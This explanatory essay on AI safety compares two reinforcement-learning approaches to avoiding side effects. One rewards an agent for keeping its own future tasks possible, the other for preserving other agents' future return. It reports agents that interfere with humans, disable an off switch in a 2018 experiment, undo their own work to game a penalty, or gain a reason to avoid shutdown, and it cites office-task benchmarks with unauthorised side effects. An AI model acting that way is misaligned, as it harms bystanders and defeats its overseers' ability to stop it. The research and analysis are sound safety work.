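# Preserving one's own future options or protecting others' future return: two ways to make AI agents avoid side effects

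## What a side effect is, and whose future it harms

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. An agent here is any system that chooses one action after another to pursue a goal, such as a robot or a program that operates a computer. Side effects arise largely because people specify what the agent should achieve but leave out most of what it should not disturb.

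Suppose a robot takes ingredients from the fridge in a kitchen shared by several university students, makes a salad and leaves the fridge door open. The remaining food spoils, and the next student cannot cook. This example comes from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's simulation, closing the door took the robot only one extra step, but every step lowered its reward by one, so the robot had no incentive to close the door unless something else in the reward made up for that step.

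A designer could add a penalty for open fridges, but nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalise that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The shared kitchen has many possible side effects too. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot chef that finishes the milk or contaminates the ingredients of a student with a severe allergy.

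Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may accept a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. They also expected such disruptions to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room or an office may already reflect what people prefer.

Agents also cause side effects outside laboratory examples. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that reached the requested goal, so completing a task is weak evidence that an agent caused no such side effects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows that evaluators face the many-vases difficulty too, because a scoring guide written before the task cannot cover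 everything that might go wrong, such as an item nobody asked for in a shopping cart.

Whether a change counts as harm depends on somebody's interests. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, economists' term for harms that an activity imposes on others. "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it", they wrote. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has developed several measures of side effects, defined them differently on the podcast AXRP, as impacts on the environment that are unnecessary for the agent's objective. Alamdari and colleagues call side effects negative when they impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

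These definitions can classify the same action differently. A robot that needlessly rearranges the spice jars into an equally handy order has caused a side effect in Krakovna's sense but harmed nobody. A robot that uses the last of the milk because the recipe needs it has done nothing unnecessary, but it leaves none for the next student. On AXRP, Krakovna doubted that a useful measure could ignore human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but the spill matters if the water is special in some way, even though the physical event is much the same.

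### Reward, return and value

The proposed remedies use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which behaviour earns it the most reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states, each a full description of the situation (where the robot stands, whether the fridge is open, what food is left);
- a set of actions;
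- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each such step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

Some states are terminal, meaning that the agent can never leave them and collects no further reward there. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each state.

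The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow. The value function of a policy $\pi$ gives the return to expect from each state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$ from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

Here $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward received $k+1$ steps after time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all random outcomes when the agent follows policy $\pi$. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state, and $V^{*}$ is its value function.

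Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kitchen robot gets a reward of 10 for a finished salad as it leaves and a reward of −1 for every action, and that $\gamma = 1$, so later rewards count in full. The robot opens the fridge, takes out the ingredients, chops them, serves the salad and leaves. These five actions give a return of 10 − 5 = 5. After the first three, two remain, so the value of the state it has reached is 10 − 2 = 8. A policy that also closes the fridge takes six actions and returns 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are about 2.47 and 1.22. The optimal policy leaves the door open in both cases, because closing it lowers the return and the food spoils only after the robot has reached its terminal state, when it receives no more rewards.

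### Adding a term for what comes afterwards

An auxiliary term is an addition to the task reward, meant here to discourage side effects. A bonus of 2 for a closed fridge would be enough in this case, since 4 + 2 is more than 5, but it addresses only one side effect. A more general approach is to compute the bonus from a value function.

Suppose the student who cooks next has the same recipe and the same rewards. If the fridge is closed, she can expect a return of 5. If the food has spoiled, she gives up at once and gets 0. If we add her expected return to the robot's reward at the moment it leaves, the robot gets 5 + 0 = 5 for leaving the door open and 4 + 5 = 9 for closing it. The robot should therefore close the door, even though its original reward has no term for the fridge. This holds as long as her return is given more than one fifth the weight of the robot's own. The designer no longer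 needs a list of forbidden acts, but does need an estimate of what the student can achieve from each final state, which may be no easier to get.

The arithmetic does not change if the student drops out and the robot itself comes back tomorrow to make another salad. An open fridge costs tomorrow's robot exactly what it costs the student. So there are two answers to the open door:

- The agent's reward can include its own ability to carry out possible future tasks, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed. This is a self-regarding term.
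- The agent's reward can include the future return that other agents can expect in the state it leaves behind, which is the proposal of Alamdari and colleagues. This is an other-regarding term.

In this kitchen they recommend the same action because the robot and the student want the same dish and can make it equally well.

As described so far, both terms also reward behavior unrelated to avoiding damage. A robot could raise the student's return by chopping her vegetables. Worse, it could protect its own future tasks by stopping other people from using things up. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a human eating food would make future tasks involving that food impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. They call this interference, which means departing from the default course of action for some purpose other than the current task.

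To tell the agent's own damage from everything else that happens, the designer needs a reference state to compare the outcome with. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that if this is the initial state, the obvious choice, an agent that minimises its distance from it will resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. If a student drinks the last of the milk while the robot is chopping, the missing milk counts against the robot, which then has a reason to guard the carton.

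The alternative is to compare with the state that would have resulted from a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. If the robot had done nothing, the student would still have drunk the milk, so the missing milk no longer counts against the robot. The open fridge door still counts, because it would have stayed closed. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline policy only to represent what happens by default, not to model good conduct, and if the default is bad, the agent is not the cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance.

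Doing nothing is hard to define outside a simulation, though. Amodei and colleagues observed that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense. Alamdari and colleagues use the initial state as the reference for one version of their reward. This is less risky in their setting than in most because no other agent acts until the robot has finished.

### Whose goals, whose abilities, whose position

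On AXRP, Krakovna described her future-task method as a variation on relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. She said that in all of these methods the agent preserves its future options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect as the agent's own options.

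The phrase "its own options" combines several choices that a designer can make separately. One is whose goals the future tasks represent. Krakovna and colleagues start from the people who deploy the agent. They argue that side effects matter because "we" may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later, such as put flowers in the vase for a dinner party. The agent isn't being selfish when it preserves its options, because the future tasks serve those people. Since nobody knows which tasks will come up, Krakovna and colleagues assign equal probability to all possible goal states. Alamdari and colleagues start from the other agents, and express uncertainty about what is good for them as a probability distribution over value functions.

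The calculation also depends on whose abilities it assumes. Suppose the robot screws the lid of a jar down very hard. The robot can easily open the jar again, so a value function computed from its own actions gives almost the same value as before. But a student with weak hands can no longer open it. The goal of getting at the contents is the same for both, and only their possible actions differ. Krakovna and colleagues compute the future task's value for the acting agent, regardless of who wants the task done.

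The starting position for the next task also matters. In the future-task method, the next task begins where the current one stopped, so the agent starts from its own final location, with whatever it is holding. If a robot rolls away with the only can opener, it can still open cans, but the people left in the kitchen can't. Alamdari and colleagues allow the value function to average over possible starting places for later activity, given the state in which the acting agent finished.

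A reward can mix these choices. For a comparison in their kitchen experiments, Alamdari and colleagues built a method in the style of Krakovna's that included the other agents' tasks but computed their value as if the robot would perform them with its own abilities. "Self-regarding" therefore describes how a term is computed, and we can infer little from it about whose purposes the term may serve.

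### Agents in sequence and agents at the same time

So far the robot has finished before the student arrived. Both central proposals use a form of this sequential setting. Krakovna and colleagues model a current task followed by one unknown future task, both performed by the same agent. The environment does not reset between tasks, so a broken vase stays broken. In Alamdari and colleagues' version, the others begin only after the acting agent reaches a terminal state, and they follow fixed policies and do not learn. Alamdari and colleagues chose fixed policies because, they argue, nobody can compel humans to cooperate consistently with a machine in many real settings, so the machine should treat human habits as part of its environment and adapt to them.

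The sequential setting simplifies the mathematics because a single number, the value of the final state, sums up everything the acting agent leaves to its successors. It is also an idealisation. An earlier version of the work, also titled *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that the real world does not generally divide into two such stages, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

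In the simultaneous setting, other agents use the environment while the acting agent is still working. The 2021 paper gives the example of an agent that takes a tool from a shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it stops needing it. Anyone else who needs the tool has to wait. If the agent returns the tool before it leaves, the final state is as good as if it had never taken the tool, so a term computed only from that state doesn't include the harm to those who waited.

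According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), research on side effects has typically studied passive parts of the environment, such as broken or unreachable objects, rather than bystanders who act in it. For coding agents, such a bystander can be another program. *ClashBench* (2026) places an agent on a machine where an ordinary program is already running and checks whether the agent completed its task by interfering with that program's work.

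## Rewarding an agent for keeping its own future tasks possible

In the sequential setting, the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent extra reward for how well it could do a task chosen at random from the possible future tasks. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that side effects would not matter without future tasks. For example, a broken vase makes no difference in a room that nobody will use again.

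### From a random future task to an auxiliary reward

Suppose the agent is $T$ steps into its current task and has reached the state $s_T$. The method estimates its prospects as follows:

1. Draw a possible future task $i$ from a probability distribution $F$. The task is to reach one goal state $g_i$, which pays a reward of 1. Every other state pays 0.
2. Start this task from $s_T$, with everything as the agent has left it.
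3. Let a hypothetical copy of the agent head for $g_i$ by the best policy, and discount the reward by the number of steps it needs.
4. Repeat this for other tasks and average the results.

If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from state $s$ to the goal $g_i$ under the best policy, the value of task $i$ is

$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal three steps away is worth about 0.73, a goal ten steps away about 0.35, and a goal the agent can no longer reach is worth 0. A side effect can therefore lower the value by making a goal unreachable or just slower to reach.

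The auxiliary term, which the agent receives on top of its task reward, is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = D(s_T) \cdot \beta \cdot \mathbb{E}_{i \sim F}\left[V_i^*(s_T)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{i \sim F}$ is the average over future tasks drawn from $F$. The prior $F$ is uniform, so $F(i) = 1/|\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one.

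The factor $D(s_T)$ equals 1 if $s_T$ is terminal and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. It comes from interpreting the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. A future task then begins with probability $1-\gamma$ after each non-terminal step, and with certainty once the current task ends. The factor also removes an incentive to delay finishing the task. If the average future value in some state is $x$, an agent that stayed there forever would collect $(1-\gamma)x(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = x$, the same as if it finished there immediately. Without the factor and with $\gamma = 0.99$, it would collect 100 times as much by staying.

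A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether such simple rewards, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, could stand in for more complex ones. Krakovna and colleagues expect that they often can, because complicated tasks usually break down into simple ones. For example, if the agent leaves two vases whole, it can also do a task that needs both. But the simple rewards leave out the downsides of getting to the goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had noted in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that a measure of this kind treats a state one step away as easy to reach even if that step has very large downsides.

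Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, arrived at a similar reward from another direction. They consider a designer who has not yet told the agent its true objective and who reveals it with a fixed probability $p$ at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[R(s)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s)\right]$$

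with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The averages run over all the reward functions $R$ that the designer might have in mind, and $V_R^*$ is the best value the agent could achieve under $R$. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task method as approximately the special case in which each possible objective is to be in one particular state and all states are equally likely. In their formula, the weight on future ability follows from $p$. A designer who expects to give the real instructions after 100 steps on average would set $p = 1/100$. The future-task method has no such rule for $\beta$.

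### Choosing the weight

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ that still allows the agent to complete its current task. A small example, with invented numbers, shows what this involves. A robot earns 1 for making an omelette. Breaking the egg lowers the average value of its future tasks by 0.2. The robot could also cook carelessly, which saves effort worth 0.1 but sets the kitchen on fire and lowers the average future value by 0.5. Its options are then worth:

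- 0 if it does nothing;
- $1 - 0.2\beta$ if it cooks carefully;
- $1.1 - 0.5\beta$ if it cooks carelessly.

Careful cooking is the best option when $\beta$ is between 1/3 and 5. The robot leaves the eggs alone if $\beta$ is higher and burns down the kitchen if it is lower.

Another NeurIPS reviewer worried that with a high $\beta$, the agent might never make breakfast because there is always some chance of needing the eggs for a cake later. The reviewer called this "analysis paralysis". The authors agreed and answered that the designer has to set $\beta$ low enough for the current task to succeed.

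Krakovna said on AXRP that, in practice, the designer starts with a high weight and reduces it until the agent starts to do something. She acknowledged that the steps may be too large. In the omelette example, a designer who tried 6 and then 0.3 would go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that sets the kitchen on fire. She and her colleagues had found a range of workable values in one of their test environments, but she did not know whether more complex environments would have one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider this tuning procedure insufficient in general for the same reason. Attainable utility preservation also has this problem. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), its original formulation offers no principled way to choose the weight.

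### Why the ability to return to the start is not enough

An older and simpler auxiliary term rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state $s_0$. This reversibility reward is a special case of the future-task reward in which the only future task is to reach $s_0$. It works as long as the agent can do its job without doing anything irreversible.

A robot cannot make an omelette without breaking an egg, and once it has broken one, it cannot restore the kitchen to its starting state. It has then lost the whole reversibility reward, so it loses nothing more by starting a fire. In the example above, both ways of cooking would now lose the same auxiliary reward, and the careless one would score 0.1 higher at any $\beta$. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would not help either, because it would forbid the omelette however much the omelette was worth,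 as Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018.

The uniform prior solves this because it makes the reward depend on how many states the agent can still reach. Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, and ignore discounting and everything else in the room. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight combinations. After it breaks one vase, it can reach four, and after it breaks all three, only one. The average future value therefore falls from 1 to 1/2 after the first vase and to 1/8 after all three, whereas the reversibility reward drops to 0 as soon as the first vase breaks.

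One reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper thought reversibility had an advantage in places with many fragile things. In a museum, their method would need a future task for each statue, while a single reward for being able to return to the starting state would cover them all. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the starting state is itself one of the possible goals, so their method penalises everything that the reversibility reward penalises. This is true when the method sums over all states. In their experiments, however, they estimated the sum from a sample of ten tasks, and in a museum such a sample might not involve a particular statue.

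The eight combinations include those in which the robot has smashed vases, and equal probabilities give these pointless states the same weight as desirable ones. Lindner and colleagues illustrate the danger of such indifference with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of its waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna was more hopeful about how the states are described. If the description contains only features that matter to people, such as a vase's colour but not the positions of its molecules, equal weights might be good enough.

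### When the agent has a reason to interfere

So far the reward only measures how many tasks remain possible, regardless of who or what makes the others impossible, so the agent may take food away from a human who is about to eat it. To define the problem exactly, Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent with no current task. It should follow the baseline policy $\pi'$, for instance by doing nothing.

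Formally, they set the task reward to 0 in every state, so that the agent collects only the auxiliary term. The value of a policy $\pi$ from the initial state is then

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the baseline policy, that is, if $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

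The example has only two states. We can read $x_0$ as "the food is on the table" and $x_1$ as "the human has eaten it". Action $a$, standing by, leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$. Action $b$, keeping the food away from the human, leaves the world in $x_0$. No action leads from $x_1$ back to $x_0$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$.

In $x_0$, a future task with goal $x_0$ is worth 1, and one with goal $x_1$ is worth $\gamma$ because it takes one step. In $x_1$, the first goal is out of reach and worth 0, while the other is worth 1. Neither state is terminal, so the auxiliary rewards are

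$$r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) = (1-\gamma)\beta\,[F(0) + \gamma F(1)], \qquad r_{\text{aux}}(x_1) = (1-\gamma)\beta\, F(1)$$

where $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ are the probabilities of the two goals. Both policies collect $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$ at the start. After that, standing by brings in a further $\gamma\beta F(1)$ in total, and withholding the food brings in $\gamma\beta[F(0) + \gamma F(1)]$. Withholding the food is therefore better whenever

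$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

If the two goals are equally likely, this is always true. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent gets 0.95 for withholding the food and 0.545 for standing by. The incentive to withhold disappears only if a future task needs the food with probability at most 1/11. A designer cannot assume the probability is that low, because useful things are the ones future tasks are likely to need.

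### Comparing the agent with one that followed the baseline

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent no reward for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Their method also runs the baseline policy from the initial state for as many steps as the agent has taken, which leads to a reference state $s'_T$. For each future task, a hypothetical reference agent starts from $s'_T$ and heads for the same goal as the acting agent. Whichever agent arrives first waits for the other, and the acting agent receives the reward only when both have arrived. If the human eats the food under the baseline policy, the reference agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the acting agent gains nothing by preserving the food.

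The value of the future task now depends on both starting points:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

In a deterministic world, where every action has only one possible outcome, the slower of the two agents settles the matter, and the value becomes the smaller of their separate values:

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\left(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\right)$$

In the two-state example, the reference agent is in $x_1$ after the first step. An agent that withholds the food no longer earns anything for goal $x_0$, and it still earns only $\gamma$ for goal $x_1$ because it needs one more step to get there. With the same numbers as before, its total falls from 0.95 to 0.5. Standing by still yields 0.545, so it is now the better policy.

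The minimum also connects this method to relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. If $R(x; y)$ is the discounted reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, calculated in the same way as $V_i^*$ above, the penalty for an agent in state $s$ with reference state $s'$ is

$$\text{penalty}(s, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\left(0,\, R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\right)$$

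This is the average loss of reachability compared with the reference state. Gains do not offset losses. For a single goal that takes $n$ steps from the agent's state and $n'$ steps from the reference state, the loss is

$$\max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'})$$

The agent cannot change $\gamma^{n'}$, because it depends only on what the baseline policy would have done. Subtracting the loss from the agent's reward therefore affects its choices in the same way as adding the minimum, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce the same incentives in a deterministic world. Krakovna said on AXRP that she found this reassuring, because relative reachability had started as a formula that seemed to capture impact but now followed from the idea of unknown future tasks.

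They also prove that the baseline removes the interference incentive. For any policy $\pi$ in a deterministic environment,

$$W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

At each step and for each task, the minimum cannot exceed the value from the reference state. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the reference state, so it receives that value in full, and no other policy can receive more. This proof applies the factor $1-\gamma$ at every step, so it does not cover policies that end the current task early. Random events need a more careful comparison, which is in the chapter on simultaneous agents.

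Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the definition identifies the best policy for an agent without a task but does not rank the others. Once the agent has a task, it has to leave the baseline policy, and there may be several ways to reach the goal, some of which interfere with other people. Krakovna agreed that the definition does not cover this and said she had no satisfying answer.

Another limitation is that the minimum neither rewards nor penalizes the agent for extending its abilities beyond what the baseline would have left it. In one of the 2018 experiments, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With an inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses of reachability did not prevent the agent from disabling the switch, while those that counted any change did. But counting every change also discourages improvements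 that people would welcome, as the 2018 paper acknowledges.

### Starting the baseline once or at every step

The reference state depends on when the baseline policy starts. In what Krakovna and colleagues call the initial mode, the baseline starts at the beginning of the task, so the reference state is how the world would be now if the agent had never done anything. In the stepwise mode, the baseline restarts at every step from the agent's previous state, so the reference state is what would have happened if the agent had left out only its last action.

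In 2018 they preferred the stepwise mode because it avoids a problem they called offsetting. For example, an agent might earn a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. In a simulation, an agent with a discounted relative-reachability penalty and this baseline took the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to undo the deviation. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance. The stepwise agents left the vase safely off the belt.

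The 2020 paper gives another example, in which this preference is reversed. An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. We want the agent to close the door behind it, although this takes an extra step.

The stepwise mode fails here even with inaction rollouts, which designers usually add to predict what will happen later if the agent does nothing further. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. At the next step the door is already open, so the broken vase has become part of the default. Closing the door would save the vase but bring the agent no reward. Krakovna said on AXRP that the stepwise baseline would even penalise closing the door.

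In the initial mode, the baseline is still a world in which the agent stayed at home and the vase is whole. The agent loses future-task reward if the vase breaks, so it has an incentive to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the initial mode. The agent should undo its action in the door case, because it opened the door only to get out, but not in the conveyor belt case, where its purpose was to save the vase. They propose using the task reward to make this distinction. If the agent earns a reward in every state in which the vase is whole, rather than only once for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back.

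Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A continuing reward high enough to prevent the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of the states in which it collects that reward. Many tasks have no distinct state of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its work also has a reason to avoid being shut down. On AXRP, Filan added that a designer could hardly list all the good consequences of something like a cure for cancer. Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but called this "a bit hacky".

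The initial mode also becomes less meaningful the longer an agent acts because, as Krakovna observed, the world in which it never acted grows more and more different from the present one. Doing nothing may also be a poor standard from the start. The 2018 paper gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing for a moment, the car would crash, so a stepwise baseline does not penalise it for spilling coffee on the seats. Lindner and colleagues note that starting the baseline earlier may not help, since the agent may have taken over from a human driver while the car was moving.

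### What the agents did in the experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small environments made of squares in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. It earns 1 for reaching a goal, such as a coin. There were four kinds:

- **Sushi.** A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a human, who eats it at the end of the belt. The shortest path to the agent's goal leaves the sushi alone. On a longer path, the agent pushes it off the belt.
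- **Vase.** A vase stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the agent can go around it.
- **Box.** A box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer one pushes it to the side, from where the agent can still move it.
- **Soko-coin.** The agent has to collect two or three coins with as many boxes in the way, and it can reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it cannot retrieve them. Coins disappear when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible.

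The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. Some agents calculated the future-task values exactly, and others estimated them with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal as inputs. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.3 to 1000 and kept the highest one at which the agents still earned enough task reward, which meant all of it for the exact agents and at least 90% for the neural-network agents. They averaged the results over the last 1,000 episodes of training, with 10 repetitions for the exact agents and 50 for the others.

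The figures are interferences per episode for Sushi and side effects per episode for the rest:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
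| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward prevented the side effect only in Vase, the one environment in which the agent could reach its goal without an irreversible step. In Box, the agent ends up on the other side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it cannot return to its starting state, and pushing the box into the corner does not reduce its reward any further. The 0 for reversibility in Sushi means little because the belt moves whatever the agent does, so the starting state is always out of reach and the reward never changes. Krakovna called this an artefact of the environment.

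Sushi is also the only environment where the baseline made a difference. In the others, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. An agent without auxiliary reward ignored the sushi, but the exact future-task agent took the longer path in every episode to push it off the belt. It stopped doing so when given a baseline. With the neural network, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

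The exact agents all learned the best policy for their reward, so their results show what the reward encourages. The neural-network agents also made estimation errors. They still broke the vase in about one episode in eight. With three boxes, they caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without an auxiliary reward, but only the neural-network agents could run at that size.

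One reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues questioned whether the method could be used outside small gridworlds, since it seems to require the best policy for every possible goal. The reviewer argued that someone who had all those policies would probably also have one that avoids side effects. Krakovna and colleagues answered that finding a good policy for a well-defined goal is a separate problem from defining the goal, and that their method needs only estimates of the values, which a neural network can supply. The reviewer accepted the response as a whole. Another reviewer said that the simple gridworlds made it hard to tell whether the method would work in more complex environments, but considered the analysis of incentives the paper's main contribution. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that basic tests in more realistic settings were still missing, such as whether an agent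 would walk around the vases in an ordinary room.

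## Rewarding an agent for the future return of others

Alamdari and colleagues rate a final state by the return that other agents can expect from it. These agents follow fixed policies and start only after the acting agent has finished. The future-task method instead rates the state by what the acting agent itself could do next.

### The reward for the final state

The acting agent does not know exactly what is good for the others, so the designer gives it a finite set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions and a probability $P(V)$ for each. A function $V$ gives, for every state, the return that others can expect if the acting agent stops there. In a kitchen with five students, each function could give one student's expected return. If there is only one student, each function could correspond to a meal she might be planning to cook. A function could also combine the returns of several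 people. The acting agent therefore does not need to know how many others there are or which actions they can take.

These values need not be optimal, whereas Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent will carry out each future task optimally. If a student always looks for the salt on the same shelf and gives up when it isn't there, her value function can reflect that habit.

While the acting agent is working, it receives only its own task reward $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. When an action $a$ takes it from state $s$ to a terminal state $s'$, it also receives a payment for the state it leaves behind:

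$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

$F$ combines the possible values of $s'$ into one number, and $\gamma$ appears because the others' return begins one step later. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are called caring coefficients. The agent keeps its original reward and ignores everyone else when $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, and it ignores its own task reward when $\alpha_1 = 0$. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could choose coefficients that make the agent deliberately harm others, as a negative $\alpha_2$ would.

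In most of the experiments, the other agents were trained first, which provided both their fixed policies and their value functions. The acting agent was then trained by Q-learning with the new reward. All the environments were small and deterministic, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and no discounting. The acting agent either knew the others' value function or had only a few candidates to consider.

### Three ways to combine the values

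Alamdari and colleagues propose three versions of $F$. The first is the expected return:

$$\sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, V(s')$$

The second is the worst case, meaning the lowest value that any function with a positive probability gives to $s'$:

$$\min_{V \in \mathcal{V}:\, P(V) > 0} V(s')$$

The third counts only losses compared with the initial state $s_0$:

$$\sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\, \min\left(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\right)$$

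An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. A robot has finished using a shared trolley in a corridor ten steps long. Ana and Ben work at one end and Chloe at the other. Each has a 1/3 probability of being the next to need the trolley, and whoever does gets a reward of −1 for each step taken to reach it. The trolley originally stood two steps from Chloe. The robot can put it back there, leave it in the middle, or leave it two steps from Ana and Ben. For now, suppose that the robot's own reward is the same for all three.

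| Final place of the trolley | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Expected return | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Ana and Ben | −2 | −2 | −8 | **−4** | −8 | −8 |
| In the middle | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | **−5** | −7 |
| Near Chloe, as before | −8 | −8 | −2 | −6 | −8 | **−6** |

Leaving the trolley near Ana and Ben gives the highest expected return, because two people gain six steps each and only one loses six. Leaving it in the middle gives the best worst case. If only losses count, the robot should put the trolley back, since it gets no reward for Ana and Ben's gain to offset the full penalty for Chloe's loss. Alamdari and colleagues found the same three-way split between these objectives in a gridworld where six agents shared a doll.

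The worst-case version ignores how likely each value function is. Even if there were only one chance in a thousand that Chloe would need the trolley, it would still end up in the middle. Alamdari and colleagues suggest in the 2021 version of their work that this may help avoid rare disasters. But the whole term becomes useless if one possible user does equally badly wherever the trolley stands, and worse than everyone else. The minimum is then the same for every final state, so the robot has no reason to consider anybody.

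The first two versions reward the robot for helping people as well as for not harming them. The third, which takes its minimum from Krakovna and colleagues, is meant only to discourage harm. But an agent may still cause some harm and then do just enough good to make up for it, as the 2021 paper points out. Suppose the robot breaks a tool, which sets Ana back four steps, and moves the trolley four steps closer to her. Her value is then the same as at the start, so the robot loses no reward. Ana's gains can make up for Chloe's losses only if the designer combines everybody's returns into one value function instead of giving each person their own.

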